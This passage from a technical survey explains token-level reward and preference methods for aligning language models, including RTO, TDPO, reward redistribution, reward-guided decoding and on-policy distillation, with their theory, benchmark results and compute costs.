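The experiments used Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, and compared RTO with versions of it that assigned the same rewards to other positions. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, adjusted for style. In both benchmarks, a language model judges the responses.

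| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO, all rewards on the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, rewards at the ends of sentences | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, rewards at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| DPO scores as shaping only | 27.5 | 19.2 |

SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, scored 25.5 and 14.5, so RTO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 over the best simple alternative was small.

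The three RTO rows have the same total reward for each response and differ only in how it is distributed across tokens, so they are the paper's best evidence that token-level rewards help. In the last row, the researchers subtracted the sum of the DPO scores from the final token's reward to make the total equal the ordinary reward model's score. Performance hardly changed, which shows that the benefit comes from the timing of the rewards.

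Timing can matter even though shaping leaves the optimum alone. With shaped rewards, the return from a prefix $s$ onward is lower by $\Phi(s)$. This acts as a baseline that depends only on the prefix, so it changes the noise in the update but not its average. PPO's critic benefits as well:

$$\delta_t = r'_t + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t) = r_t + \big(\hat{V} + \Phi\big)(s_{t+1}) - \big(\hat{V} + \Phi\big)(s_t)$$

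Shaping the rewards is the same as adding $\Phi$, the running total of the DPO scores, to the critic's estimates. For an optimal model, $\Phi$ is proportional to the change in value since the prompt. PPO therefore starts with a rough estimate of each prefix's value, which is hard for a critic to learn.

### Do token rewards need less data?

Zhong and colleagues also claim a theoretical advantage for the token-level formulation. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens and responses have $H$ tokens. Each token's reward is the logarithm of its probability under some powerful model, and the learner must find the most probable response under that model. Assume that this response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. A learner that receives only the total reward for each response may have to try all $A^H$ responses, while one that receives the token rewards needs at most $A^{\min(\xi + 1, H)}$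 attempts. With a two-token vocabulary, three-token responses and $\xi = 1$, that is 8 attempts compared with 4. For a fixed $\xi$, the gap grows exponentially with response length.

The saving comes from ruling out prefixes. A log-probability is never positive, so adding a token never raises the running total. Once a prefix's probability drops below $A^{-\xi}$, the learner can discard every response that begins with it.

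This gap does not contradict the statistical equivalence of the two formulations, which Huang and colleagues noted. The gap is between two kinds of feedback, whereas the equivalence concerns two descriptions of the same feedback. The proposition assumes the learner receives a reward for every token, which human comparisons of whole responses do not provide. It also relies on one particular division of the reward among tokens. If all the reward moved to the last token, every total would stay the same, but the learner could not rule out any prefix.

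Even real token rewards help less when good data already exist. Jia and colleagues consider a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of trajectories, each with only its total reward. They fit step rewards by least squares so that the sums match the totals. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimated return of a policy $\pi$ is then off by no more than a constant times

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

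where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ reaches any state and action more often than the policy that wrote the data. Learning from totals is therefore at most polynomially harder in $H$ than learning from step rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) sharpens this for fixed datasets and puts the price at a single extra factor of $H$. For a response of 500 tokens that factor is 500, which is large in practice but nothing like an exponential.

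The search problem in *DPO Meets PPO* starts with no data, so there is no coverage and the theorem doesn't apply.

Coverage is hard to achieve for text. Jia and colleagues emphasise that $C$ concerns single steps, so it can be exponentially smaller than the same ratio for whole trajectories. This advantage disappears when the states are full prefixes, because the last prefix and the last token together are the whole response. Small increases in probability at each token multiply over a long response, as importance ratios do, so $C$ can become very large. Step rewards don't remove this problem, because learning from them also depends on coverage.

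The practical version of RTO learns its token scores from the same comparisons that an ordinary reward model would use, so the scores contain no extra information about what people want. RTO matched PPO with about an eighth of the data, probably because optimisation was easier. The comparison of reward positions supports this explanation, as does the conclusion of Jia and colleagues that any observed gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms.

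### Losses with a different optimum

Other methods build token-level terms into the DPO loss. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (TDPO; Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts by maximising, separately at each prefix, the next token's expected advantage minus a KL penalty. TDPO defines the advantage as if the reference model writes the rest of the response, so the optimum is the earlier rule that scores each token by its average reward over the reference model's continuations. In the two-token example, that rule opened with A 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the response-level optimum.

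TDPO needs no special assumption about preferences between tokens. For finished responses, the advantages of any policy add up to the total reward minus a constant for the prompt, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry model still applies. In terms of the policy, the score of a response becomes

$$\sum_t \left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

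The first term is the same as in DPO. The second term makes each bracket an advantage under the reference model, and this advantage averages to zero over that model's choices. DPO and TDPO would therefore learn different policies even with unlimited comparisons from the same people, and only DPO's policy would maximise reward minus penalty over whole responses.

In practice the difference has been small and inconsistent. When Zhong and colleagues tested TDPO on Llama-3-8B, it scored 20.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.4 for DPO, but both scored 13.2 on Arena-Hard.

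Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, aim for the same per-prefix optimum as TDPO but make a much stronger assumption. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a separate preference at every position:

$$P(y_{w,t} \succ y_{l,t}) = \sigma\big(S(s_{w,t}, y_{w,t}) - S(s_{l,t}, y_{l,t})\big)$$

The score $S$ is the $Q$-value or the advantage under the reference model. Each comparison of whole responses labels the pair of tokens at every position, up to the length of the shorter response. The two tokens in a pair follow different prefixes, so the loss includes a correction for how good the prefixes already are.

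Whole-response preferences generally don't satisfy this assumption. In the example, the token-level preference model predicts that A beats B 27% of the time at the first position. But if the reference model writes the responses and people judge them by total reward, responses beginning with A win 39% of comparisons, and the first position is labelled accordingly. The theorem that TBPO recovers the per-prefix optimum holds only if the token-level preference model is true. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as a surrogate and warn that a naive decomposition could favour choices that look good locally but turn out badly.

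Their experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TBPO with $Q$-values | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO with advantages | 60.7 | 70.5 |

These tests measure whether preference training has damaged other abilities, so they provide little evidence about whether the token preferences are right. On 200 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, TBPO also had the highest length-adjusted win rates, and its responses were shorter than those of the other methods.

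In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep DPO's log-ratios but give each token its own weight. They first train an ordinary DPO model and take its token scores $\hat{r}$. In a second round of training, they multiply each log-ratio by $1 + \alpha \hat{r}$ in the preferred response and by $1 - \alpha \hat{r}$ in the rejected one. High-scoring tokens therefore count for more in preferred responses and less in rejected ones. The loss is the same as DPO's when all weights equal 1.

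The derivation replaces the policy's own prefixes with a fixed distribution and optimises each token's immediate reward, so its objective is strictly separate for each token. The resulting loss doesn't preserve the response-level optimum. A token with a weight of 1.5 needs only two thirds of the log-ratio to contribute as much as a token with a weight of 1, so different weights lead to different policies. The derivation also drops a term that doesn't depend on the policy, on the assumption that this can't change which policy ranks higher. That is correct for a single comparison, but when people disagree about a pair, training fits the proportion who chose each response, and omitting the term changes the resulting policy.

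TGDPO did better than DPO in nearly every test on four combinations of model and data, all using models from 2024. On AlpacaEval 2, the gains ranged from 1.7 to 6.2 points. TGDPO was also more stable when training continued until the loss converged. One DPO model fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, about where it had started, while TGDPO stayed at 43.9%.

The token scores may not have produced these gains. Scores from a much weaker DPO model worked almost as well, with 42.8% instead of 43.9%. In the better run, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and the scores used $\beta = 0.01$. By the published formula, a token that DPO had made ten times as likely would have a weight of only 1.012. Weights so close to 1 seem unlikely to change training this much. A run with shuffled weights would help settle the question.

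### Redistributing the reward

Redistribution leaves the reward model alone and divides its score among the tokens. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* does this by scoring every prefix and rewarding each token with the change (a method called RED):

$$\tilde{r}_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

The changes add up to the score of the whole response minus the score of the bare prompt. This is potential-based shaping with the reward model's score as the potential, so RED leaves the response-level optimum unchanged. RED requires no assumptions about people's preferences between tokens. Whether it speeds up training depends on how accurately the reward model scores unfinished text, which it was not trained on. In the paper's example, someone asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the word "Yes" alone accounts for 0.40 of the response's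 0.80.

On a question-answering dataset, GPT-4 preferred the responses of a LLaMA-7B model trained with PPO and RED to those of the untrained model 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for ordinary PPO. With the newer Llama 3 8B, RED won more often than ordinary PPO (44.5% compared with 38.0%) but also lost more often (31.5% compared with 25.5%), so the margin of wins over losses was almost the same for both. In a small study, 20 people picked the best of three responses to the same kind of question and could choose more than one. They picked RED's responses 42.0% of the time and ordinary PPO's 23.5%. The RED policies had also moved further from the reference model, so part of the gain may come from moving faster under the same training budget.

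A method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights did worse than ordinary PPO, with a win rate of 28.5%. The paper suggests that attention is a poor guide to how much credit each token deserves. Another possible cause is that the attention method divides a score that depends on the complete response, while RED's reward for a token depends only on the text up to that token. Dividing a complete score can distort the training signal even if the total stays the same, because PPO credits a token only with the rewards from its position onward. If a reward of 1 is split equally among four tokens, the last token is credited with only 0.25, even if it decided the whole outcome.

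In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question whether finer credit is better. People judge claims, instructions and tone, which mostly take at least a sentence to express, and their labels are noisy. Assigning credit to single tokens may therefore amplify errors in the reward model. S2T-RLHF first divides the response's score among its sentences. It replaces each sentence with variants, measures how the score changes, and uses a bargaining formula to give each sentence a positive share. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, again in positive proportions.

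The shares add up to the original score, but this doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. In practice, the method multiplies PPO's advantages by token weights, which, unlike adding a potential, can change the average update. Because the shares are positive, every sentence in a response with a positive score also receives credit, even if it is false.

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model. GPT-4o-mini preferred S2T-RLHF to ordinary RLHF in 53% of comparisons and preferred ordinary RLHF in 36.5%. S2T-RLHF also beat a version with only the sentence step, by 54.5% to 35.4%, and one with only the token step, by 48.6% to 41.6%. The narrower margin over the token-only version suggests that token-level credit contributed more to the final result than one would expect from the argument for sentences. This is consistent with the results for RTO, which scored better with rewards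 at every token than with rewards at the ends of sentences. The support for the sentence step comes from training stability. At high learning rates, the token-only version was more prone to instability early in training, while the sentence-only version stayed comparatively steady.

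## Choosing each token by a score at generation time

Token scores can also steer a model that no one retrains. The reference model stays frozen, and at each prefix $s$ the software reweights the probability of every candidate token $a$ by a score $q$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(q(s, a)/\beta\big)$$

This is the earlier rule for the best policy, with $q$ in place of $Q^*$ because no one can compute $Q^*$ for real text. The methods below differ mainly in their choice of $q$.

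### Averages over the reference model's continuations

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* trains a prefix scorer, a network that predicts the final reward if the reference model writes the rest of the response. At each prefix, the method maximises the expected value after the next token minus a KL penalty for that token alone. This is the averaging rule that chose the wrong first token in the earlier two-token example.

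There are two ways to train the scorer. In the simpler one, the reference model writes complete responses, and the scorer learns to predict the final reward from every prefix along the way. The other, CD-Q, adjusts the value of each prefix towards the average of the scorer's own values one token later:

$$\hat V(s) \;\leftarrow\; \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \hat V(s, a)$$

CD-Q can learn from responses that another model wrote, as long as the reference model's next-token probabilities are available.

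The scorer can then reweight single tokens or choose between blocks. To choose between blocks, the reference model generates $K$ candidate continuations of $M$ tokens each, the software keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats. If the block is as long as the whole response, this is essentially best-of-$K$ sampling, which draws $K$ complete responses and keeps the best.

The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023. When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among 6 blocks did about as well as choosing among 50 complete responses. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, reweighting single tokens helped little, while choosing between blocks helped substantially but fell short of best-of-$K$. Smaller blocks generally gave worse results, probably because two prefixes that differ by one token have nearly the same true value, so the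 scorer's errors can easily reverse their order. Those errors were large even on complete responses, where the scorers picked the one people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

The same scorers also worked with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining. Developers could combine a helpfulness score with a length score and change the balance between them during generation, whereas PPO or DPO would need a new training run for each balance.

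### Reward models and unfinished text

Applying an ordinary reward model to every prefix, as a 2024 method called ARGS does, takes less computation. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can give prefixes any scores, because comparisons of finished responses don't determine them. For example, a perfectly trained reward model could score every unfinished text zero, and generation would then follow the reference model until the last token.

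Scoring prefixes this way was safe in reward redistribution because each token's reward was the change in score, so the intermediate scores cancelled in the total. They don't cancel during generation, where each score directly changes the probability of a token. In practice, reward models can apply some of what they learn from complete text to prefixes, so the scores can still be useful even though the theorem shows that they come without a guarantee.

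Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes. If people preferred one response to another, PARGS treats the first $i$ tokens of the preferred response as preferred to the first $i$ tokens of the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that a response with the first prefix beats a response with the second.

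That probability depends on how the authors of the data finished their responses, whereas the episode optimum needs the value when the optimal policy finishes them. In the two-token example with $\beta = 1$ and data from the reference model, PARGS would open with A 39% of the time, compared with 58% for the optimum. Rashid and colleagues express the mismatch as a ratio:

$$\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \propto \frac{\pi_i(y_{\le i} \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_{<i} \mid x)}$$

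Here $\pi_i$ is the best policy for writing prefixes of length $i$, and $\pi_{i-1}$ is the best policy for prefixes one token shorter. For the episode optimum, both probabilities would have to come from a single distribution over complete responses. Computing them would require summing over every possible continuation, so Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch between the two policies to keep the method fast.

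They tested PARGS on GPT-2-large for summaries and Llama-2-7B for dialogue, both now far out of date. The table gives the average reward from a separate reward model.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| Controlled Decoding, single tokens | 0.32 | −1.08 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested |
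| Best of 10 responses | 2.20 | 0.17 |

Each average covers 100 prompts and has a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The gain from training on prefixes is clear for summaries but not for dialogue. ARGS also did much better than the reference model on summaries, so its prefix scores were informative.

### How small errors grow with length

The reference continuations that Controlled Decoding uses can also give the optimal value of a prefix if the scorer learns the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ instead of the average reward. But when $\beta$ is small, a few rare continuations with high rewards dominate this average, so sample estimates of it are unreliable.

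Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study what happens when the estimates are slightly wrong. In one example, the reference model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is acceptable only if it contains no c. With correct values, the sampler chooses a and b equally often. If the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, the sampler chooses a 52.4% of the time. Compared with the correct distribution over strings, about 19% of the probability is then misplaced for strings of 100 letters, 55% for 1,000 letters and 98% for 10,000. If $\varepsilon$ is the relative error and $H$ the length, the misplaced share grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it approaches its maximum.

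Every string in this example is still acceptable, so the errors distort the distribution without lowering the reward. Other errors lower the reward too. Suppose each token is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the optimal policy chooses 1 with probability 0.73. If the value estimate lags one token behind, it is the same for both options, so the sampler chooses 1 with probability only 0.5.

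Errors don't build up in this way when the estimates are the exact values for some other reward. As noted earlier, the log-ratios of a DPO model always meet this condition, but training a network to predict values by regression doesn't ensure that it will. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why implicit values like DPO's have worked better in practice for choosing single tokens, although they may be harder to learn.

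### Deleting tokens and trying again

Rohatgi and colleagues limit the damage with a sampler called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. Let $\hat W(s)$ be the estimate of $\exp(V^*(s)/\beta)$. From a prefix $s$, VGB adds token $a$ with weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \hat W(s, a)$ or deletes the latest token with weight $\hat W(s)$. (It also stays where it is half the time, which ensures that the process settles down.)

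To see why this works, multiply each weight by the reference model's probability of the prefix where the move starts. Adding $a$ to $s$ and deleting it again then have the same weight:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\hat W(s, a) \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, a)\,\hat W(s, a)$$

In the long run, a random walk with this symmetry visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its possible moves. A complete response has only one possible move, deleting its last token. If the walk uses the true final reward, the weight of that move is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(R(x, y)/\beta)$, which is the optimal distribution up to a constant. The estimates for unfinished prefixes don't appear in that weight, so they affect how long the walk takes but not how often it eventually produces each response.

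If every estimate is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the truth, the number of moves in one run of the walk grows roughly as $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$. A run may stop at an unfinished text, and repeating it until it produces a complete response brings the total to about $H^3$. A known modification lowers this to about $H^2$, which still suggests about a million moves for 1,000 tokens, instead of 1,000. Without value estimates, one can draw complete responses and accept each with a probability that depends on its reward, but this can take exponentially many attempts.

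The experiments were small and didn't use human preferences. With Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a tiny model from 2024, VGB produced Python test cases whose lengths matched the target distribution better than those from token-by-token sampling (error of 69.8 compared with 92.2). The two methods were about equal in the variety of the tests and the types of object they used. In another task, the model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". A rule that only blocks the next "e" can let the model start a sentence that it can't finish naturally without one, and a judge model rated VGB's sentences more coherent. To save time, the implementation stopped at the first complete response, which can bias the results.

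### When greedy choice is enough

Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring next token and never revises earlier choices. Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025) study when this can work for a system that has to learn what users want, in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*. In each round, the system answers a query one token at a time and then receives a noisy score for the finished response. Its regret is the total amount by which its responses fall short of the best ones.

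Without further assumptions, learning is impossible in practice. If the query stays the same, the vocabulary has $n$ tokens and responses have up to $L$, then over $T$ rounds the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least proportional to

$$\min\big(\sqrt{n^L\, T},\; T\big)$$

With a vocabulary of ten tokens and a maximum length of 20, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds for the first $10^{20}$ rounds. A good response may begin with a token that looks no better than the others, so the system has to try nearly every possible response.

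Shin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that adding the same token to two texts of equal length never widens the gap in utility between them:

$$|u(y, a) - u(z, a)| \le |u(y) - u(z)|$$

Greedy choice is then provably nearly optimal if text after the end of a response never adds utility and the first departure from the best response lowers utility only slightly. These conditions rule out the main way greedy choice fails, where an early mistake looks harmless but greatly lowers utility later.

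Language can violate the main assumption. "It is true that" and "It is false that" are about equally good openings, but adding "the Earth orbits the Sun" to both makes the first much better than the second. Shin and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring distances between the internal representations of texts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). They found that the average distance between two texts shrank as the texts shared more final tokens. However, these distances don't measure differences in what people prefer, and the theorem needs the condition to hold for every pair of texts, not just on average.

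### Sharpening responses and sharpening tokens

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give a clean contrast between the two levels, using the model's own probabilities as the score. Sharpening a distribution means raising its probabilities to a power $\alpha > 1$ and normalising again, which favours whatever was already likely. Lowering the temperature, a standard setting in text generation, does this to each next-token distribution separately. Sharpening whole responses gives a different result:

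$$\text{by token: } \pi(a \mid s) \propto \Big(\sum_{z} p(a, z \mid s)\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\quad \text{by response: } \pi(a \mid s) \propto \sum_{z} p(a, z \mid s)^{\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the original model and $z$ runs over the continuations after token $a$. The first formula adds up the probabilities of the continuations before applying the power, so a token can score highly by having many mediocre continuations. The second favours a token with one very likely continuation.

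The next table follows their example, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Responses have two tokens, and $\alpha = 2$.

| Response | Original model | Sharpened by token | Sharpened by response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.444 | 0.390 | 0.561 |
| ba | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.219 |
| bb | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.219 |

Lowering the temperature for each token makes the most likely response, "ab", less likely. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of "ab" approaches 0 under token-level sharpening and 1 under response-level sharpening. The example also violates Shin and colleagues' assumption, because the openings a and b differ in probability by 0.11, but the gap grows to 0.17 after adding b to both. Greedy decoding starts with b, the more likely opening, and therefore misses "ab".

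Both kinds of sharpening follow from the earlier formulas. If the reward of a response is its log-probability under the reference model, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1 + 1/\beta}$, so $\alpha = 4$ corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$. Low-temperature sampling maximises the separate per-token objective with the same penalty, where each token's reward is only its own log-probability.

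Karan and Du sample approximately from the response-level distribution. Their method generates a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It accepts or rejects each rewrite with a probability based on how likely the old and new versions are. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. The GRPO version was trained on mathematics problems from the same source as MATH500. Of these tests, AlpacaEval 2 comes closest to measuring human preference.

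| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Sharpening by response | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |

Low temperature alone produced more than half of the gain on MATH500, but it made the model worse on AlpacaEval 2. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, sharpening by response also beat GRPO by 59.8 points on HumanEval. That gap is weak evidence for the method, because GRPO had lowered Phi's score below its starting point.

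Later work keeps the distinction and tries to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the two kinds of sharpening fundamentally different. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that the response-level distribution differs from the original mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens. Their sampler concentrates its rewriting on those clusters instead of choosing positions at random.

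### Using a model's own log-ratios

Two recent methods get a preference score from language models' probabilities, without a separate reward model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (AAD; Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a DPO model and the fine-tuned model it started from. At each prefix, AAD picks the token with the highest ratio of the DPO model's probability to the starting model's. It considers only tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. Without this filter, a token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand would have a ratio of ten and could be chosen over every sensible token.

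AAD aims to remove the starting model's bias. Even an optimal DPO model can give a higher probability to the worse of two responses if the starting model strongly favoured it. Dividing by the starting model's probability leaves only the estimated advantage. But this advantage applies when the DPO policy generates the remaining tokens, while AAD picks the token with the highest ratio at every step. In the two-token example with $\beta = 10$, the opening token A has a negative advantage, so AAD would open with B and earn a reward of 1, although choosing A and then c would earn 2.

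A judge model preferred AAD to greedy decoding from the same DPO model in 71.5% of comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 75.2% for the 13-billion-parameter one, both from 2024. For Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, it preferred AAD in 75% of comparisons with one preference dataset but only 54% with another. Human judges preferred AAD to greedy DPO decoding in 58.7% of comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They made 502 judgements across four baselines, or roughly 125 for each, so this result is only just distinguishable from an even split. Results with PPO-trained models were mixed.

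Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, handle preferences that a user states in words, such as a dislike of games as a way to study. They compare the model's probabilities with and without the stated preference $p$ in the prompt, and score a response by

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) + \lambda\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, p) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the log-probability given the preference. Zhang and colleagues use $\lambda = 20$, which strongly favours text that the preference makes more likely. The score is a sum over tokens, but REAR uses it to rank complete responses, or partial ones during a tree search, and does not change the next-token distributions.

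With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024), greedy decoding scored 67.0 on a test of following stated preferences. Two methods that adjust each next-token distribution scored 64.2 and 68.5. Picking the best of 16 responses with REAR scored 74.1, and tree search scored 77.7. Ranking longer stretches of text scored higher in this comparison, but REAR also used far more computation than greedy decoding. REAR didn't fix forgetting in long conversations. With 100 turns between the stated preference and the question, the best score was 7.2, up from 4.0.

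### Computing cost compared with training

These methods need more computation for every response than ordinary generation from a trained policy. The next table uses the papers' figures where available. Best-of-$N$ methods can generate their samples in parallel, so the waiting time may grow less than the computation.

| Method | Computation per response (ordinary generation = 1) | Training needed |
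|---|---|---|
| PPO or DPO | 1 | language model |
| PARGS, Llama-2-7B with a small reward model | 1.5 | reward model |
| PARGS, GPT-2-large with a large reward model | 5.3 | reward model |
| Best of 10 responses | 10 | reward model |
| AAD | about 2 | DPO model |
| Sharpening by response | 8.8 | none |
| REAR, best of 16 | at least 16 | none |

Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates about as many tokens to answer a set of problems as GRPO generates in one training pass over the same number of problems, if GRPO draws eight responses for each. GRPO usually draws 16, which makes 120,000 responses per pass for the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The sampler would generate as many extra tokens after about 15,000 answers. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to update the model's weights, and training may need several passes. Even so, training is likely to take less computation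 for a model that answers millions of similar requests. Generation-time scoring is more attractive when users want different things, because the software can change the score for each request.

Developers can also use the slower method to create training data. Berdoz and colleagues trained a DPO model on a tenth of a preference dataset, generated better responses with AAD, and used them as the preferred examples in further rounds of DPO. With ordinary decoding, the resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained on the full dataset.

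## Copying a teacher's distribution one token at a time

A second model can supply a complete next-token distribution to copy, instead of scoring tokens. On-policy distillation, introduced earlier, does this with a teacher model at each prefix of the student's own responses. In its usual form, it is the clearest example in wide use of a separate objective for each token.

### How the student learns

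Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an article that the AI company published in October 2025, describes a simple form of the method, which evaluates only the tokens that the student sampled. The advantage of token $y_t$ at prefix $s_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. An ordinary policy gradient update uses these advantages. Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, $r_t$ is minus the KL divergence from the student's next-token distribution to the teacher's, so the update reduces that divergence. Code that already has a KL penalty needs only one changed line, which puts the teacher in place of the reference model.

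The company sets the discount factor to zero, so each token is credited only with its own log-ratio. It calls larger values "more mathematically correct" but found that they didn't improve performance, and gives no figures for the comparison.

In one of its examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that the ice melts. The tokens that begin the mistaken approach get large penalties, but the wrong final answer gets none because it is entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

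A single sampled token gives a noisy estimate of the divergence at its prefix. As *KL for a KL* (2026) explains, computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary removes this noise, and using only the $k$ most important tokens is a cheaper compromise. Either way, the average update depends on the student's current probabilities. *OPDArena* (2026) derives the average push on the raw score of token $v$, which is

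$$\pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\big(r(v) - \bar r\big)$$

where $r(v)$ is the log-ratio of $v$ and $\bar r$ is the average log-ratio at the prefix. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 50% each, while the student gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. The push towards the neglected token is only 0.007. With the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's choices instead, it would be 0.499. This is one reason to start with supervised training on the teacher's responses, as Thinking Machines Lab did.

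It is less clear whether the student needs to write the responses. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the source of the responses separately from the direction of the divergence, mainly with Llama 3 models from 2024. On medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's own responses and 73% with the teacher's. The reverse divergence, used in the formula for $r_t$, worked better on the student's responses than on the teacher's, while the forward divergence worked well on both.

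Several developers report using on-policy distillation or close variants. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, and *GR-OPD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026), developers use it to train small models from large ones, to merge several specialists into one model, and to stop later training from erasing earlier abilities. A large part of its appeal is that it can take less compute than reinforcement learning. The Qwen team reported 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

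### The local term and the future term

The divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses is a sum over positions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Like the gradient of the KL penalty, the gradient of this sum has a local part and a part for each token's effect on later prefixes. With $r_t$ as the reward, the earlier policy gradient argument gives

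$$-\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]}_{\text{local term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{u > t} r_u\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]}_{\text{future term}}$$

Setting the discount factor to zero drops the future term. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) shows that the local term is the exact gradient when the prefixes stay fixed. It is only a semi-gradient of the divergence over whole responses, because it leaves out how the student affects which prefixes occur.

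Suppose a teacher answers half of its mathematics questions with a proof and half with a calculation. The student can copy the calculations perfectly, but its best proofs still have a divergence of 2 from the teacher's. The local term trains the student to begin a proof half the time, which gives a total divergence of 1. Beginning a proof only 12% of the time would reduce the total to 0.57, the minimum over whole responses. The future term therefore discourages openings that the student can't continue as the teacher would.

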